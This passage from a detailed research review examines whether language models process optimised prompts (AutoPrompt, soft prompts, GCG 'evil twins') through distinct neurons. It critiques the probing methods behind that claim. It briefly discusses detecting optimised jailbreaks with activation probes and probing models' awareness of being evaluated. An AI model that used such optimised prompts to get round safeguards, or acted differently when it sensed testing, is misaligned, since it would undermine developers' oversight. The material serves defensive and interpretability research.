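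Kervadec and colleagues did not test their probes on token prompts from another search algorithm or on random gibberish, though doing so would have narrowed down these possibilities. The "unseen" tasks are all fact retrieval, like the training tasks. *AutoPrompt* (2020) also covered sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), and a probe trained on fact-retrieval prompts might not recognise prompts for those tasks.

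### How many neurons the prompt types share

The researchers also compared prompts without a probe, by checking which neurons each template activates. OPT's nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero, so every neuron is either off or positive. They counted a neuron as active for a template if it was positive for more than 20% of the subjects. For two templates A and B for the same task, they calculated

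overlap = 100 × (neurons active for both A and B) / (neurons active for A, B or both)

Overlap between templates of the same type ranged from 33 to 66 on average, and overlap between types from 13 to 26. Suppose two templates each activate 100 neurons and have 40 of them in common. Together they activate 160 different neurons, and the 40 they share are 25% of these, so their overlap is 25. If two templates activate equal numbers of neurons, as in this example, these ranges mean that templates of the same type share about 50 to 80% of their active neurons, and templates of different types about 23 to 41%.

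Kervadec and colleagues do not report how many neurons a template activates in total, so it is unclear whether an overlap of 23 to 41% is low. If each template activated a random 30% of all neurons, two templates would share about 30% of their active neurons by chance. If each activated only 5%, the overlap expected by chance would be about 5%, and even 23% would mean that the types share far more neurons than chance predicts.

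The overlap figures for templates of the same type may also be too high. The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix also pairs every template with itself, which always gives an overlap of 100. If the researchers did not remove these pairs before averaging, a true overlap of 20 would come out as 33 with six templates per task.

Among templates of the same type, those that activate more of the same neurons also agree more often on the answer, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.66. Between types, the correlations are only −0.04 to 0.13, so an AutoPrompt template that activates many of the same neurons as a human template is hardly more likely to give the same answers than one that activates few of them. This would be expected if the model could reach an answer through different sets of neurons. However, overlap between types may vary too little to produce a strong correlation.

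### The words that activate each type's neurons

Kervadec and colleagues then looked for neurons that are typical of one prompt type, and asked what text activates them. A neuron qualified as typical of a type if it met three conditions:

- It was among the 20% of neurons that this type activated most often across tasks.
- It was among the 20% that each of the other two types activated least often.
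- It was in the top quarter of neurons by gradient, meaning that a small change in its value would have a relatively large effect on the probability of the model's preferred answer.

Very few neurons passed:

| Model | All MLP neurons | Typical of human | Typical of AutoPrompt | Typical of soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m | 98,304 | 14 | 4 | 58 |
| OPT-1.3b | 196,608 | 6 | 4 | 238 |

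If the conditions were independent, a neuron would have a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.2% chance of meeting them all for a given type, which would give about 197 neurons per type in OPT-350m and 393 in OPT-1.3b. This benchmark is rough, but all the actual counts are below it, and those for human and AutoPrompt prompts are far below. Apparently, few of the neurons that one of these types activates often are almost unused by the other types, which is evidence against largely separate pathways.

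To find out what the typical neurons respond to, the researchers ran Wikipedia text through the models in windows of 15 tokens. For each neuron, they listed the 500 vocabulary items that went with its highest average activation. They combined the lists for each prompt type and scored how strongly item v is associated with type t:

score = n(v, t) × log [ P(v, t) / ( P(v) P(t) ) ]

Here n(v, t) is the number of times the item appears in the lists for that type. The logarithm is positive when the item appears in those lists more often than expected from its overall frequency. An item therefore scores high only if it is both frequent in the type's lists and distinctive of them.

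For OPT-350m, the top items for human prompts are nearly all English words, such as "why", "noticed" and "really". Many of the AutoPrompt items are programming terms, such as "handler", "iterator" and "filename". The soft prompt items are punctuation, fragments of code and garbled characters. For OPT-1.3b, the human and soft prompt lists are similar to those for OPT-350m, but the AutoPrompt list has more ordinary words, such as "extreme", "early" and "monitor".

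The AutoPrompt lists come from four neurons in each model. Apart from variants in spelling and spacing, no item can appear more than four times, so a coincidence between two or three neurons can put a word near the top. The researchers report similar results with looser thresholds that include more neurons, which gives the lists some support. They also warn that the method is noisy and sensitive to rare tokens that happen to excite a neuron, such as "magikarp", the name of a Pokémon. Programming terms are presumably uncommon in Wikipedia, so their averages are based on few occurrences and are more likely to be extreme.

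Kervadec and colleagues argue that these neurons do more than register odd characters as the model first reads them, because the typical neurons are spread over many layers. About a third of those for soft prompts are in the first layer of OPT-350m, but the AutoPrompt ones are all in later layers. The argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the hidden state can carry information about the original tokens into later layers.

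### The case for a separate pathway

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that "only natural language prompts recruit a genuinely linguistic circuit". They also think that the pathway for unnatural language is more than a set of accidental connections that particular prompts trigger. Some neurons respond to machine-generated prompts across many tasks, the models answer these prompts with confidence, and other researchers had found that some optimised prompts also work on models they were not optimised for. Kervadec and colleagues speculate that the pathway arises from the models' shared design and the web text they were trained on.

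The results do not fit well with the idea of a single pathway for unnatural language. Soft prompts and AutoPrompt templates have little neuron overlap, and probes separate them easily. However, the search for typical neurons could not have found a shared pathway, because it kept only neurons that the other two prompt types seldom activate. It would have excluded a neuron that responds to all unnatural input, since both machine-generated types would activate it.

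The researchers also did not ablate any neurons to see whether the optimised prompts stopped working. The gradient condition selects neurons for which a small change would affect the output, but the researchers did not switch those neurons off. Rakotonirina and colleagues later favoured an explanation based on ordinary language processing.

The differences may shrink in larger models. Overlap between prompt types tended to be higher in OPT-1.3b than in OPT-350m, and the AutoPrompt neurons responded to more ordinary words. Kervadec and colleagues note this trend but leave it for further work, since they had only two models to compare.

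The researchers say their main limitation is that they show how processing differs but not why. They do not know how neurons that respond to brackets and code could help a model name the right continent, and can only conjecture that chance connections formed during training push it towards the right area of meaning. They also caution that they studied one family of English-language models, one set of tasks and two search algorithms. Neither OPT model had undergone instruction tuning, which they say might significantly change how a model responds to unnatural input.

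## Can a probe tell an optimised prompt from the natural prompt it imitates?

Kervadec and colleagues could not rule out that their probes had detected what the model was about to write. Melamed, McCabe and Huang reduced this problem by probing evil twins. They tested 17 open models and a small one of their own, and found that sparse probes could still separate twins from natural prompts with high accuracy. They also ran two baselines, comparing natural prompts with other natural prompts in one and with random prompts in the other. Accuracy was close to chance on both, as one would hope for two sets of natural prompts, but this is very surprising for random ones.

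### Making the pairs

The open models come from five families and have between 135 million and 3 billion parameters. Nine are base models, trained only to continue text. The other eight are instruction-tuned versions, trained further to respond to requests.

For each open model, the researchers took 300 natural prompts from each of four datasets. Alpaca, OpenHermes-2.5 and Dolly-15k contain instructions, and WikiText-103 contains Wikipedia text. OpenHermes-2.5 is synthetic, so some of the "natural" prompts are readable text that no person wrote.

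They then ran GCG on each prompt for up to 500 steps, using the evil-twin objective. They stopped the search early if the KL divergence fell to 5 nats or below, and discarded any twin that finished above 10 nats. These limits are fairly loose. At 10 nats, a typical continuation of the natural prompt is about 22,000 times less probable after the twin, and at 5 nats about 150 times less probable. A probe might therefore detect some difference in the upcoming output.

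The filter left these numbers of pairs out of 1,200:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 1,144 | 1,079 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 1,073 | 1,118 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 887 | 682 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 671 | 1,081 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 532 | 1,079 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 891 | 765 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 638 | 624 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1,156 | 1,068 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,121 | – |

About 77% of the searches succeeded, but the rate for individual models ranged from 44% to 96%. The filter removes the prompts that were hardest for GCG to imitate, and these may be different for each model. If a probe does better on one model than on another, the difference could come from the surviving prompts rather than the models. The researchers don't report how many of the surviving pairs come from each dataset.

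The researchers trained their own model on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories for small children, with a vocabulary of 46,137 whole words. In the open models, the optimised twins contain word fragments and strange symbols that a probe might recognise. The story model's twins contain only whole words and punctuation. For "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." the search found a string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" and ends "waved glanced dancers." Of 5,000 prompts, 2,043 had a twin that passed the filter. These twins still differ from the originals in ways other than word order. In both printed examples from this model, the twin has 20 tokens and the natural prompt has 11.

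### The probe and its reported accuracy

The researchers followed the method of Gurnee and colleagues, but used coordinates of the hidden state in place of MLP neurons. (They sometimes call these coordinates "neurons", but George Washington University's page on the work describes them as individual hidden dimensions.)

They saved the hidden state at the last token of every prompt after each layer. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the 1,121 pairs give 2,242 vectors per layer, each with 2,048 coordinates. They ranked the coordinates by mean difference and fitted a logistic regression on the top k, for different values of k.

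Their formula for the mean difference, like the one in the appendix by Gurnee and colleagues, has no absolute value. Anyone who applied it literally would miss the coordinates that are higher on twins. That would probably make the probes less accurate, so it is not a reason to doubt that they work.

Each natural prompt is paired with an optimised prompt that imitates it, so both classes cover the same topics. A probe therefore can't succeed by learning that, say, prompts about cooking are usually natural.

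Melamed, McCabe and Huang describe the probe's accuracy as high, "even with high levels of sparsity", but they published the accuracies only as plots. Readers therefore cannot tell exactly how many coordinates the probe needs to reach 90% accuracy in a given model.

### How the researchers tested the probes

The researchers also do not say how they divided the prompts into training and test sets, or state explicitly that they had a test set. They probably did, since Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes on held-out examples. The researchers do not specify whether they ranked the coordinates on the training examples alone, or whether they always put both prompts in a pair into the same set.

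If they did separate the members of some pairs, this probably did not inflate the accuracy. Splitting related examples between the training and test sets usually inflates accuracy when the examples share a label. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, give an example with voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease. The classifier's AUC was 0.892 when they divided the recordings at random, so that the same person's voice could appear in both sets, and 0.780 when they kept each person's recordings together. The random split had let the classifier do well partly by recognising individual people.

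Evil twins are different because the members of a pair have opposite labels. If the natural prompt about a web address is in the training set and its twin is in the test set, anything their hidden states have in common will make the probe more likely to misclassify the twin as natural. Separating pairs between the two sets should therefore lower the accuracy, if it has any effect.

Ranking the coordinates on all the examples would be a more serious problem, because it tends to raise the accuracy. Stanford University's *K-fold cross-validation* notes use this common mistake to illustrate the wrong way to test a classifier.

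Datta and Miranda Soberanis measured the effect on real data, with 22,277 gene-activity measurements from each of 59 people. Ranking the measurements using everyone's diagnoses before splitting the data raised the AUC from 0.711 to 0.998. They also ranked the measurements by how much they varied, without using the diagnoses. Doing this before or after the split made no difference, so the leak comes from letting the test labels influence which measurements are chosen.

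### How much accuracy could noise produce?

The evil-twin experiment has far more examples and fewer measurements than the gene study, so the effect should be smaller. To estimate roughly how large it could be, suppose a layer has 2,048 coordinates, each independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 600 natural prompts and 600 twins. The gap between the two class averages of one coordinate then has a standard deviation of √(2/600), or about 0.058.

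The 100 largest of 2,048 such gaps, ignoring their signs, are those more than about 1.97 standard deviations from zero. On a bell curve, the squares of values that far out average 5.63. The earlier formula for combining independent gaps then gives

sum of squared gaps ≈ 100 × 5.63 × 2/600 ≈ 1.88

accuracy ≈ Φ(½ √1.88) ≈ 75%

The researcher would see this accuracy after ranking the coordinates, fitting the probe and scoring it on the same 1,200 prompts. The probe's accuracy on new prompts would be 50%, because no coordinate contains any information about whether a prompt is optimised or natural.

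A less drastic mistake is to rank the coordinates on all the prompts, but then fit the probe on 80% of them and score it on the other 20%. Approximate results for both mistakes are:

| k | Same prompts for ranking, fitting and scoring | Same prompts for ranking only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | 75% | 70% |

Holding out test prompts only after ranking the features removes little of the false accuracy. *Cross-Validation Gone Wrong* shows this in a simulation with 2,000 examples and 50,000 features unrelated to the labels. A classifier using the best 20 features, chosen on all the examples, scored 61% in cross-validation.

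The effect of the first mistake also depends on the number of pairs. With 2,048 coordinates and k = 100, the mistake would give about 77% with 532 pairs, the fewest for any open model, and about 69% with 1,156, the most. Omitting the absolute value from the mean-difference formula would reduce the 75% in the main example only to about 73%.

Real hidden states differ from independent noise because their coordinates are correlated and some vary much more than others. Ranking by the raw gap favours the coordinates that vary most, even if their gaps are small relative to that variation, so a leak through the ranking could have less effect than in the table. But even with randomly chosen coordinates, fitting 100 weights and scoring them on the same 1,200 prompts would give about 62%, and correlations would barely change that.

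### What the natural-versus-natural baseline establishes

Running the whole procedure on two groups with no systematic difference measures the effect of noise more directly. The natural-versus-natural baseline does this if the researchers divided the prompts at random. They don't describe the division, but the near-chance accuracy suggests that it was random or close to it. If they had compared Wikipedia text with instructions, for example, a probe would probably have distinguished the two groups.

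If ranking, fitting and scoring on the same prompts had produced the main result, this baseline should also have been well above 50%, at least for large k. It might even have been higher than in the calculation above, because splitting 600 natural prompts leaves 300 in each group, and smaller groups differ more by chance. With 300 per group, the false accuracy at k = 100 would be above 80%. The near-chance result is therefore good evidence against this explanation, provided the researchers used the same procedure for the baseline as for the twins.

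Noise is also a poor explanation for high accuracy with only a few coordinates. Even the worst mistake in the table gives only 61% accuracy at k = 10, so a leak could add a few percentage points but could not turn a useless set of ten coordinates into an accurate probe.

The check is less sensitive for the story model, which has 512 coordinates and 2,043 pairs. The same calculation with k = 100 gives only about 61% from noise. A small leak in that model might be hard to notice.

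This baseline shows that the probe finds a real difference between the hidden states, but not what the difference is. The two groups of natural prompts differ only by chance, so comparing them cannot show whether the probe relies on, for instance, the fact that twins contain rarer tokens than natural prompts.

A normal train-test split also tests the probe only on new twins produced by the same search algorithm. Kervadec and colleagues held out whole tasks, while Melamed, McCabe and Huang do not report holding out any of their four datasets.

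### Why is the random-prompt baseline near chance?

The researchers also report "near-random accuracy" for telling natural prompts from random ones. If the random prompts are strings of random tokens, this is hard to believe at first. Most of the natural prompts they print end with a full stop, and a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands is unlikely to be one. In the early layers, the hidden state at the last position depends heavily on the last token, so a probe could do well by recognising full stops.

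Probes can also detect much subtler disruptions. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token, using pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". They then tested the probes on ordinary sentences they had damaged by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling a stretch of five. Although the probes were not trained on these damaged sentences, they separated them from intact ones with an AUC of 0.97 in both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, which Melamed, McCabe and Huang also tested.

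Those probes could use every coordinate in a layer, and they had far more training examples than the probes for evil twins. But Wang and colleagues also found that about ten coordinates, chosen from all layers with an L1 penalty, could detect grammatical errors fairly well, and that even randomly chosen coordinates did better than chance.

*From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports a similar result for single words. It compared real words with non-words made of several tokens, each in a typical position. A classifier that labels each example by its four nearest neighbours distinguished the two with up to 90% accuracy, using Llama2-7B's hidden state at the last token. So a model's hidden states can be used to detect non-words as well as damaged sentences.

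Melamed, McCabe and Huang describe their random prompts only as "randomly generated", so it isn't clear what they compared. The result has several possible explanations with very different implications.

The random prompts might be readable text, such as sentences that a language model generated without any particular instruction. The baseline would then be much like the natural-versus-natural one, and chance accuracy would be unsurprising. The experiment would also have no comparison with unoptimised gibberish, so the probe might respond to any unreadable string. This explanation fits best with the other research, but the researchers list random prompts separately from "other natural language prompts", which counts against it.

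If the baseline prompts are strings of random tokens, and their hidden states really cannot be told apart from those of natural prompts, the baseline may be the most important result in the experiment. Random strings contain rare tokens and have no grammar, just like evil twins, and the researchers may also have matched them to the twins in length. If the probe still failed on random strings, none of these properties could easily explain its success on twins, and it would seem to be detecting something specific to optimisation. But the researchers would then have to explain why random strings are so much harder to detect than the slightly damaged sentences of Wang and colleagues.

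The probe could instead be the limitation. Suppose a coordinate is close to 0 on every natural prompt, but −3 on half of the random strings and +3 on the other half. Mean difference and a linear probe would both miss this pattern, just as they would miss the neuron with moderate values on French text. The search for twins might push that coordinate in one direction, which would make twins easy to detect. But Wang and colleagues' linear probes did detect randomly damaged sentences, so this is probably not the whole explanation unless complete gibberish behaves quite differently or k was very small.

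The researchers may instead have ranked the coordinates once, on natural prompts and twins, and used the same coordinates for both baselines. Chance accuracy would then mean that the coordinates that best identify twins don't respond to random strings. Other coordinates could still identify random strings, so there would be no conflict with Wang and colleagues. The result would be good evidence that the chosen coordinates are sensitive to something more specific than gibberish. However, the natural-versus-natural baseline would be less useful. It could reveal a problem with fitting and scoring on the same prompts, but not a leak through the ranking, because the ranking could not have picked up accidental differences between the two natural groups.

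The baselines may also have used fewer examples than the main comparison, or differed from it in some other way that made the probes less sensitive. Natural and random prompts should be easy to tell apart. If the procedure fails to do so, its failure to find a difference between two natural groups is less reassuring, so the two baselines can't be judged entirely separately. The argument that noise gives little accuracy at small k doesn't depend on either baseline.

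The researchers could test whether the probe detects optimisation or only gibberish by taking a probe already trained on natural prompts and their optimised twins, and running it on random strings of the same length as the twins. Training a new probe to separate natural from random prompts would not test this, since the new probe could succeed using coordinates that the original ignores.

The answer would also matter in practice. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that a company could run a linear classifier on a model's intermediate layers to catch optimised jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce output its developers trained it to refuse. A classifier that detects any gibberish could still catch these prompts, but it might also flag harmless input such as corrupted text or accidental keystrokes.

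## What else could the probe be detecting?

An evil twin often ends in a different token from its natural prompt, contains rarer tokens, makes less sense as a sequence and may be longer, and the model responds to it slightly differently. A probe might be able to tell the prompts apart by any one of these differences, and the experiments on twins did not hold them constant.

### The last token

Melamed, McCabe and Huang probed the hidden state at the last token. In the early layers, a linear probe can often identify that token from the hidden state. In the Pythia example about the web address, the natural prompt ends in a full stop and the twin ends in "?).", which is a single token in Pythia's vocabulary. The story model's whole-word vocabulary allows fewer such differences. One of its printed twins ends in a full stop, like the original, and the other ends in an exclamation mark.

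The last token also has a large effect on the output. When the researchers deleted the full stop from "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass.", the output shifted by 14.8 nats, compared with 7.7 for deleting "Tom", the next most influential token. For the twin, the two largest shifts were 16.2 nats from deleting the full stop and 2.8 from deleting "Bee".

Rakotonirina and colleagues found that most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside their twins never occur in the Pile, Pythia's training text. But the pair formed by the twin's last token and the first token of the continuation is about as common as pairs in ordinary writing. The search therefore seems to favour last tokens that lead naturally into the continuation. This should make the endings of twins and natural prompts more alike, though many different tokens can lead into the same continuation.

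A probe trained on the embeddings, before the first layer, would measure how much the last token alone explains, because the vector at the last position does not yet contain information about earlier tokens. Melamed, McCabe and Huang do not report such a baseline.

The last token may matter much less in the eight instruction-tuned models. These models normally receive a message inside a chat template, fixed text that usually ends with a marker opening the model's reply. In the original evil-twin study, Melamed and colleagues kept the template during the search but left it out of the printed examples. The 2025 study uses the same search framework but does not mention a template. If the researchers included one when searching and probing, both prompts in every pair ended in the same token. The probe could then separate them only by using information that attention had carried from earlier positions.

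That is an inference, but two of the study's other results fit it. In the base models, the most influential token is usually punctuation, while in the instruction-tuned models it is usually a noun. A template would produce this difference by separating the prompt's final punctuation mark from the reply. The researchers also converted each layer's hidden states into next-token predictions. In the early layers, the two prompts in a pair gave similar predictions in instruction-tuned models and less similar ones in base models, which would be expected if only the instruction-tuned pairs shared a last token. Instruction tuning itself might also cause both patterns.

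The researchers report high probe accuracy overall and do not describe the instruction-tuned models as an exception. If they used templates, the last token cannot explain the results for those models.

### Rare tokens

The best-documented difference is in token frequency. Melamed, McCabe and Huang had the training text for two models, Pythia-1.4B and their own story model. In both, the twins relied more on tokens that are rare in the training text than the natural prompts did.

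They also measured how evenly each set of prompts uses its tokens. If token i makes up a share pᵢ of the set, and the set contains n different tokens, then

normalised entropy = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

This equals 1 when every token is equally common. For four tokens with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, it is 0.875.

| Model | Natural prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Story model | 0.71 | 0.90 |
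| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Natural text scores lower because a few tokens, such as "the" and the full stop, recur very often. The gap is larger in the story model, so a vocabulary of whole words removed the strange characters but not the difference in token frequency.

Normalised entropy measures how evenly tokens are used, not how rare they are. A set of prompts that used only the 100 most common words, all equally often, would score 1. The comparison with the training text is therefore more direct evidence that twins contain rare tokens.

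Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that the search may favour rare tokens because the model has had little training on them, which could strengthen their effect on the search. The starting point probably contributes too, because GCG begins with arbitrary tokens, most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, and some of the initial tokens may remain in the final prompt.

Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete at least one token from 73% of their finished twins without changing the continuation. Of the tokens they deleted, 47% were digits, punctuation, fragments of code or other non-linguistic items, compared with 24% of the tokens they had to keep. A probe could use the deletable tokens to recognise a twin even though they don't affect the continuation.

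### Unpredictable text

Common words can also form nonsense. "Grass the in together played they" contains no rare words, but a language model would assign a low probability to almost every word in it. Kervadec and colleagues measured this as perplexity, which was in the tens of thousands for their AutoPrompt templates and a few hundred for human ones. Melamed, McCabe and Huang do not report perplexity for their twins, but the token pairs in Rakotonirina and colleagues' twins suggest that it is very high.

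Hidden states carry information about this kind of disorder. Wang and colleagues' probes could detect even slightly damaged sentences, and evil twins are far more disordered than those.

Rarity and unpredictability are hard to separate in twins because a rare token is nearly always unpredictable. Shuffling a natural prompt separates them because it makes the text unpredictable without making any token rarer.

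### Length and punctuation

GCG swaps tokens but never adds or removes them, so the researcher chooses each twin's length. Melamed, McCabe and Huang do not explain how they chose the lengths. If all the story model's twins had 20 tokens, like the two printed ones, while natural prompts varied in length, a probe could do well by detecting prompts of about 20 tokens.

How well length alone predicts a prompt's class depends on the data. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines two sets of prompts that researchers use to test probes. Length alone separated test questions from ordinary user requests with an AUC of only 0.595, but harmful from harmless instructions with an AUC of 0.799.

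The probe could also be using punctuation, which is easy to detect. A natural instruction often has a single punctuation mark at the end, while the Pythia twins have clusters such as ":**" and "={" in the middle. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that 28% of all tokens in their twins were non-linguistic.

A classifier without access to the model's activations can measure the combined effect of such cues. Noël trained one on which words appeared in each prompt, ignoring their order, and it separated the test questions from the user requests with an AUC of 0.993. Running the same baseline on evil twins would take little compute. If it matched the sparse probe's accuracy, that accuracy would be little evidence that the model computes anything about these prompts beyond registering their tokens.

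### Differences in the output

The twins in the probing study can be up to 10 nats from their originals. If two prompts give different next-token distributions, their final hidden states must also differ.

Melamed and colleagues chose the KL divergence partly because a small value guarantees similar output. The guarantee comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance. This is the largest possible gap between the probabilities that the two prompts give to the same set of continuations:

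total variation distance ≤ √(KL / 2)

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the inequality is informative only when the KL divergence is below 2 nats. Because the searches stopped early at 5 nats, most of the twins probably finished above 2 nats.

The position of the difference within the reply also matters. The probe uses the state that predicts the first token, so its task would be much easier if most of the difference fell on that token, meaning that the model starts its reply very differently after the twin. If a total of 10 nats were instead spread evenly over 40 tokens, the first token would account for only 0.25 nats.

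The probe can only use a difference within pairs if it goes in the same direction for most of them. For example, twins might generally leave the model less certain about how to begin. This explanation is most plausible in the late layers, where the hidden state is closest to the output.

Paraphrases offer a simple test of whether the probe is detecting differences in the output. GPT-4's paraphrase of the star-formation prompt is ordinary English, but it changed the output much more than the evil twin did. If the probe labels such paraphrases "optimised", it may well be detecting that change, but if it labels them "natural", it must be using something else.

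### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the *control task*, which researchers often use to check a probe. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model, using 45 categories. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

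| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the neural network's success is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents because the network can memorise almost any labelling. This is a reason to use probes with little capacity. When Hewitt and Liang restricted the linear probe to ten combinations of its inputs, its control accuracy fell to 64.0% while its real accuracy stayed at 97.0%. Limiting the number of coordinates, as a sparse probe does, should also make memorisation harder.

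A probe can score highly on a control task without having too much capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained part-of-speech labels by prompting the model itself, and this method scored 74% on a control task even though other tests suggested that it had little ability to learn a task on its own. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy depends on the probe alone, since the model's vectors may already contain what the control task requires. Hewitt and Liang saw something similar when they compared ELMo's layers. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but less selective, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

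The main limitation of random labels is that they break the label's link with the confounds as well as with the property of interest. Suppose every twin contained rare tokens and no natural prompt did. A probe that detected only rarity would score 100% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, so it would look perfectly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but that conclusion is safe only if nothing else predicts the label.

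A better control for a known confound shuffles the labels only among examples that share the same value of the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might be detecting only position. The paper shuffles the success labels among states at the same position and trains a second set of probes on them. All 50 original probes scored higher than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they were detecting more than position.

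The same approach would work for the last token of a prompt. In a made-up set of 800 prompts, 400 end in a full stop, and 360 of these are natural. Of the other 400, 360 are twins. Guessing from the last token alone gives 90% accuracy.

| Labels | Probe that reads only the last token | Probe that also reads something else |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 90% | 99% |
| Shuffled across all prompts | 50% | 50% |
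| Shuffled among prompts with the same ending | 90% | 90% |

Shuffling across all prompts makes both probes look highly selective, but shuffling only among prompts with the same ending reduces the first probe's advantage to zero and the second's to nine points. Researchers could also shuffle within bands of length, token frequency or perplexity, provided each band contains both natural prompts and twins.

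### Format in other probing studies

Confounds have misled researchers probing for other properties, such as *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Studies usually train a probe to separate benchmark questions from real user requests. But many benchmark questions are multiple-choice, so the probe could be detecting their format instead.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the format and purpose of prompts separately. Real user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Another language model rewrote some of them as benchmark questions, with four answer options where the topic allowed. The conversational tests were opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark. The probes were ordinary logistic regressions on the last token's hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

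The standard probe trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, matched for length. A second probe trained on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. These are the shares of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluations at layer 24:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
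| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was detecting format rather than style. It labelled nearly all the reformatted user requests as evaluations and missed every conversational test. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

Once format stopped being a shortcut, the second probe found a linear signal in the hidden states that separated the groups regardless of format. So if a probe for optimised prompts turned out to rely on rare tokens, the model might still have another signal of optimisation, which a probe could find with better training data.

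However, Devbunova tested the second probe on held-out prompts from the same four groups. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets, so the probe may have learned to recognise the source. Small flaws in the rewriting also had large effects. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites at first included an answer, and the standard probe labelled only 55–70% of them as evaluations. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%.

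*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model represents types of reasoning differently. Qwen3-14B answered 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used regression to predict each hidden state from the question's source benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response. When they subtracted this prediction and trained a new probe on what remained, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

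Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation, but their test could hardly have given another result. Each type of reasoning came from one benchmark, so the source and the label carry the same information. Removing everything that the source predicts makes the average hidden state almost identical for all three types, which leaves a linear probe very little to use. This would also remove a real representation of reasoning type. The researchers acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and they leave a test without the source variable to future work. They do show that their three benchmarks cannot be used to distinguish reasoning type from source. The number of answer options alone doesn't explain the separation, because a probe still did almost perfectly on the two benchmarks with four options.

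Anyone who corrects for confounds in evil twins could make the same mistake. Removing everything that predicts whether a prompt came from GCG would remove the label itself. The correction has to use properties that vary within both the optimised and the natural prompts, such as length or the last token.

### An experiment with matched gibberish

Running the trained probe on random strings would be a start, but researchers could learn more by running it on several other kinds of prompt too. Each kind shares some properties with the twins but not others:

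| Prompts | Gibberish | Tokens chosen by the search | Output matches the natural prompt's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Evil twins | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed searches | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shuffled twins | Yes | Yes, but in a new order | Usually not |
| Random strings | Yes | No | No |
| Shuffled natural prompts | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Natural prompts with random tokens in front | Partly | No | Yes, after filtering |

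The researchers can easily remove two of the confounds in advance. They can end every prompt with the same token and prevent the search from changing it, and they can give each twin the same number of tokens as its original.

To control for token frequency, the researchers should draw the tokens in the random strings at the frequencies found in the twins, because drawing evenly from the vocabulary would probably produce even more rare tokens than the twins contain. They could also make the twins less unusual by limiting the search to common English tokens, as Melamed and colleagues did.

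Perplexity is the hardest to match, because the perplexities of natural prompts and twins may hardly overlap. Penalising unnatural text during the search would help, but it makes the twins worse imitations. Matching the different kinds of gibberish with each other is more realistic. The researchers could generate extra random strings and keep a subset whose perplexities follow the same distribution as the twins'. Devbunova did this for prompt length, using 30 bins.

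Melamed, McCabe and Huang have already discarded about 4,800 strings, across the 17 open models, from searches that missed the KL limit. But these searches may have failed because their prompts are unusually hard to imitate. In the original study, for example, every search for "I started eating healthier." finished between 17.7 and 26.7 nats. It would be better to run several searches on each natural prompt from different starting tokens, and to use only the prompts where some searches succeed and others fail.

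Shuffled twins have the same length and token frequencies as the originals, and the same last token if it stays in place. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling the other tokens usually destroys the prompt's effect. The average overlap with the original continuation fell to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sensitivity to order varies between model families, so the researchers would need to check the output of each shuffled twin.

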